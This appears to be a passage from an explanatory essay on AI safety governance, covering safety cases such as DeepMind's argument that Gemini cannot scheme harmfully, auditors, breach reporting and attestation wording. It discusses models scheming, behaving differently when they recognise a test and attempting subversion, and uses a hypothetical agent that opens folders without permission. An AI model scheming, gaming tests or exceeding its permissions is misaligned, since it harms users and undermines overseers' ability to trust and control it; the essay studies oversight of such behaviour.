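Some researchers hope safety cases can bring this imperfect evidence together. Britain's nuclear industry has used them since 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

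A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each. Google DeepMind published one for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one.

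Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months trying to break this argument. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, challenges the premise about stealth with two accidents in which one change in the wrong place did the damage and nobody needed to hide anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty code.

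DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied a definition that included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss falls below that threshold, but the CrowdStrike failure cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and one counterexample is enough to damage the premise. The reviewers also judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim that Gemini would lack the dangerous abilities in actual use.

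The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and didn't know whether it had used the safety case to make any decision, so they may have held a research exercise to the standard of a release document. They could criticize the argument only because DeepMind had published it.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how AI researchers generally use safety cases. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument. AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that tests found nothing bad enough to stop its release. Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin the case before training and maintain it until they retire the system. Otherwise the case may become "paper safety", a document that approves what the company has already decided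 to do. Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues think his complaint fairly describes safety cases done badly.

With an early start, the company in the folder case would have named unauthorised access as a hazard and chosen an acceptable rate before anyone knew that the actual rate was 2 in 10,000. A company that sets the limit afterwards can choose one that its product already meets.

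### Leaving the decision with the developer

The developer has the data and the people who understand the model, and can switch it off within minutes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as an attempt to use that expertise. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. The paper argues that because AI changes quickly, a detailed rule written too early could lock in the wrong policy.

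OpenAI's own procedure gives this position some support. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It cites the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the restraint the company intends.

However, OpenAI says only that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of directors. If review is optional, the staff who make a doubtful decision may also influence whether anyone reviews it. California's checks are also incomplete. Singer and colleagues write that the state needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

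### Giving the decision to a regulator

A regulator has no sales to lose, and it can compare companies and hold them all to one standard. It could also find out whether the same flaw had appeared in a competitor's agent, which the company in the folder case cannot know. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies, which would help the regulator see the evidence early.

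The main objection is that a regulator might be too slow. Apollo's page lists reports on five OpenAI models between 11 December 2025 and 9 July 2026, an average of one model every seven or eight weeks. An AI regulator that worked at the pace of America's car regulator would often rule on a model that was already two versions old.

The regulator could instead concentrate on matters that change more slowly, such as the acceptable rate of unauthorised access. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy, a common set of categories in which developers would disclose their safety choices without being required to make particular ones. If one developer stopped testing after 10,000 runs and another after a million, officials could see the difference and ask why. This would make developers easier to compare, but each would still decide whether its own model was safe enough.

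### Independent verifiers

In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection organisations. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that AI needs similar bodies before its first disaster. Specialist inspectors could build up experience across many companies and hire faster than most governments can.

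Koivula and Tlaie also describe how such a system can fail. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. An AI inspector also has less to work with than a boiler inspector, who can compare a measured pressure with the strength of the metal.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how far a reader can rely on an audit. The first matches the best current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so an auditor who certified a model today would have to take some of the developer's statements on trust.

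To protect independence, the paper recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and that staff observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditors and AI companies. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, similar to the American board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits.

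### Reporting everything

A legislature could also stop companies from deciding on their own that a breach is not a safety issue. Developers would report every breach, and nobody could close a case unless someone outside the company agreed. This would help when a company sincerely misjudged a danger, because outsiders would hear about the breach whatever the company thought of it.

Outsiders could report flaws under the same system. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a shared centre to pass reports to every developer affected. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection for good-faith research, if the researchers follow established practice.

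The folder agent alone would produce about 365,000 reports a year, about 90 times as many as Boeing sends the FAA. The developer could report the pattern once and keep a running count, but someone would then have to decide which breaches belonged to it. That decision can hide a new danger, as when Boeing added a later failure of the MD-11 bearing to its 2007 case.

The outsider who must agree also needs the full evidence, which Boeing did not give the FAA in 2007. A fully public register would also be a problem, because attackers could follow a clear description of how to defeat a model's safeguards.

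### Attesting only to tests

Some evaluators avoid the word "safe" because they think nobody can yet know enough to use it. Apollo reported in July 2026 that it "did not find evidence" that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. The tests probably could not have supported a stronger claim.

But a comparison with earlier models doesn't show whether those models were safe. If an evaluator compared each model only with the one before, five successive 20% increases in risk might each seem too small to matter, yet together they would make the last model about two and a half times as risky as the starting one. Apollo reduces this problem by including older models in some of its comparisons. Cautious wording also leaves the release decision to someone else. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 even though Apollo had refused to assess it.

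### Facts, processes and outcomes

The company in the folder case could sign three quite different statements. One attests to a fact:

> "From 2 to 6 November we ran version 4.2 of the agent 10,000 times, with the tools and permissions listed in the annex. It opened a folder without permission in two runs. We left out no runs."

A second laboratory could repeat the test. The statement can still mislead if the company chose easy tasks, so the annex matters as much as the result.

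Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, according to Mowshowitz.

The company could also attest to a process:

> "An engineer who did not build the agent reviewed both breaches within five working days. The file contains the evidence she saw, her reasons and a colleague's written objection."

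An auditor doesn't need to know how to measure the danger to check whether a company followed its procedure, and the Illinois audits that begin in 2028 will mostly be of this kind. Barrett and colleagues argue that high-risk AI, like aviation and nuclear power, needs evidence about the developer's processes and organisation as well as its product. But a company can follow its procedure and still reach the wrong answer, as Boeing did with the MD-11 bearing.

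Customers mostly want to know about the outcome:

> "In the uses listed in the annex, the agent will open folders without permission no more than ten times a day on average (95% confidence). This statement lapses if we change the model, its tools or its permissions."

Ten breaches a day is 2 in a million runs, so the company would need about 1.5 million runs without a breach to support the number. It would also have to show that its tests resembled customers' work and that the agent behaved the same way when it recognised a test. The company can get the extra runs with more computing time, but researchers have no agreed way to establish either of the other two points.

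Apollo's assignment at OpenAI includes different kinds of claims. One is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". This concerns the past, so complete, tamper-proof records would largely settle it. Another is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable, which is a prediction about attempts that may look nothing like the ones in Apollo's tests. The second claim would deserve much less confidence, even if someone signed both in the same words.

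An outcome attestation can be proved wrong quickly, which is an advantage over the usual private decision that a defect is harmless. After one day and 5 million runs, the company's logs should show whether the agent opened about ten forbidden folders or a thousand, provided that the company's monitoring catches the breaches and someone outside the company can read the logs.
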